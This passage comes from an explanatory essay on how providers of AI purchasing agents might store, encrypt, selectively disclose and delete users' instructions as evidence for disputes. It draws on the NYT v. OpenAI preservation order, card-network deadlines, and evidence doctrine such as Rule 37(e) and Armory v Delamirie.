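An American who places an order by phone may therefore have to dispute the broker's order ticket without any record of what she said. A shopper is in a similar position if her agent's provider kept only the compiled policy.

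US regulators punish firms for failing to keep written messages. In December 2021, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay the SEC $125 million after its staff had discussed business on personal phones and the firm had not kept the messages. The penalty was for the missing records, not for any conflict between a message and an order ticket.

These rules could already cover some AI agents. If a client typed "put €2,000 into something safe" to an investment firm's own agent, the firm would probably have to keep the sentence for five years. If she used another company's agent, the firm would record the agent's order, and her sentence would stay with the other company. Five years would be too long to keep records of most concert ticket purchases, but a provider can still keep the words and the order together for a shorter time.

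### When stored prompts became evidence

A court can override a company's deletion policy, as happened in the copyright case *The New York Times v. OpenAI*. OpenAI normally removed deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days. The newspaper and other publishers argued that these conversations might show users obtaining copies of their articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

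The order affected users of the free and paid consumer versions of ChatGPT, who weren't parties to the case. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, or business customers whose agreements kept OpenAI from storing their data. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection in June.

The continuing duty ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case and offered to search for the relevant ones instead. Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

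A provider that stores users' instructions so it can settle ticket disputes could face the same kind of demand in an unrelated case. Removing names might not be enough, since a message about a mother's chemotherapy and a concert on a certain date could identify the family to anyone who knows them. A court can override the provider's retention schedule, so the surest protection is for the provider not to have a readable copy.

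### Ways to limit who can read the text

| Design | Who can read the text before a dispute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user holds the text, and others hold a commitment | The user | She may lose it, or delete a message that hurts her case |
| Encrypted escrow | Nobody acting alone | Lost keys, or a court order to the key holders |
| Disclosure of the disputed passage | Whoever stores the text | The passage may mislead without its context |
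| Deletion after the dispute window | The provider, until the deadline | Late claims |

A provider can combine these designs. With encrypted escrow, software encrypts the conversation and splits the key into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it. The user, the provider and a dispute service each hold one share. The dispute service can then open the text with either the user or the provider, even if the other refuses.

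Suppose each of the three holders independently has a 5% chance of losing its share during the storage period. The text stays readable if at least two shares survive, which has a probability of 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or about 99.3%. The chance of losing the text is therefore about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single key.

Escrow protects nothing if the provider leaves a readable copy in its backups or debugging logs. Escrow also makes errors harder to find, because a provider that can't read old instructions can't check whether the compiler dropped other users' wishes too. The provider could run that check before it seals the text, or keep a readable sample from users who agree.

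The provider must commit to each message separately, each with its own salt, so that part of a conversation can be disclosed without the rest. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* requires a similar technique for constraints. In a dispute, the ticket buyer could reveal her request, the agent's restatement and her reply, but show only a hash of the message about her mother.

The hotel guest might also withhold a later message that said, "Actually, anywhere is fine." The signed record should state the number of messages, so that the provider can see if one is missing and ask the adjudicator to read it in private. Dummy hashes like those AP2 allows would defeat this check. Partial disclosure can't keep the guest's health private, since the passage about it is the one she needs to prove.

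When the provider deletes a message, it should also delete its copy of the salt. The commitment can then stay in a permanent public log without exposing the request to guessing. The user can keep her own copies of the message and the salt. In the EU, the provider must also tell anyone it shared the text with that the message was deleted, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

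### A retention schedule for the ticket purchase

Suppose a New Yorker's agent buys the back-row tickets by credit card on March 1, 2027, for a concert on September 1. Her card statement arrives on March 31. The schedule uses the card deadlines that apply to her purchase. The 90-day and one-year periods after the concert are suggestions.

| Date | Event | What happens to the text |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | The agent buys the tickets | The buyer and the provider keep the messages, and an outside custodian keeps the commitments |
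| May 30 | Her last day to report a billing error | No change |
| June 29 | Visa's 120-day minimum for keeping the order confirmation ends, if it runs from the purchase | No change |
| August 28 | The latest the card issuer could resolve an error she reported on May 30 | No change |
| September 1 | The concert | No change |
| November 30 | 90 days after the concert | The provider offers her a copy, deletes unrelated messages and seals the rest in escrow |
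| September 1, 2028 | One year after the concert | The provider deletes the sealed text and its salts, unless she has complained or asked it to wait |
| March 1, 2033 | New York's usual six-year limit for contract claims ends | The custodian deletes the commitments |

All of these card deadlines pass before the concert, and a provider that adopted the AI Act's six-month minimum could delete her request on the day of the concert. The retention period should therefore start on the date of the event if that is later than the purchase. For MiFID II recordings, the period starts on the day the firm makes them, but the start date matters less when the period is five years.

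For purchase C, the provider should keep the request and the refusal just as long, because the buyer may not learn until much later that good seats were available.

A complaint should stop the deletion of only the conversation it concerns. From September 2028 until 2033, the buyer can still prove her request with her own copy and the custodian's commitments, but the provider no longer holds a readable record of it. In France, the usual limit for such claims is five years. If she lived there, the provider would struggle to justify keeping everybody's ticket requests that long, but she could use Article 18 to ask it to keep hers.

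### What an adjudicator may infer from missing text

Courts have long drawn conclusions from a party's failure to produce evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith didn't produce them, so the judge told the jury to value them as the finest that would fit the setting.

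In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party should have preserved electronic data for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so and can't replace what it lost. If the loss harms the other side, the court may do what is necessary to cure the harm. It may presume that the data was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to deprive the other side of it. The rule doesn't bind a card network and might not bind an arbitrator, but both can use its distinction between carelessness and intent.

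| What happened to the instruction | A reasonable inference |
|---|---|
| The provider deleted it on a fair, published schedule, before any complaint | None, so the policy keeps its presumption unless the buyer produces her own copy |
| The provider never saved it, or lost it too early through carelessness | The policy loses its presumption, and the adjudicator accepts the buyer's account if it is plausible |
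| The provider deliberately deleted it after she complained | It supported her on the disputed point |
| The buyer had the provider erase it before any dispute | None against either side, though she may find her claim hard to prove |
| The buyer deliberately destroyed the only copy after complaining | It may have hurt her case |

The first row applies only if the retention schedule is fair. Otherwise, a provider could publish a policy of deleting every instruction after an hour, before any buyer could complain, and avoid any inference against it.

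If the provider has deleted the text but the commitment and salt survive, the adjudicator can still verify a buyer's screenshot, which would otherwise be weak evidence. The adjudicator types out the message exactly as it appears in the screenshot and checks it against the commitment. A match proves that the screenshot is accurate, but a mismatch proves much less because a typing error would also cause one.

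Any inference should cover only the disputed term and things people plausibly ask for. Suppose the provider deleted the buyer's message the day after she complained about purchase B. The adjudicator could reasonably accept she had asked for seats near the stage, but would need other evidence to believe she had asked for backstage passes.
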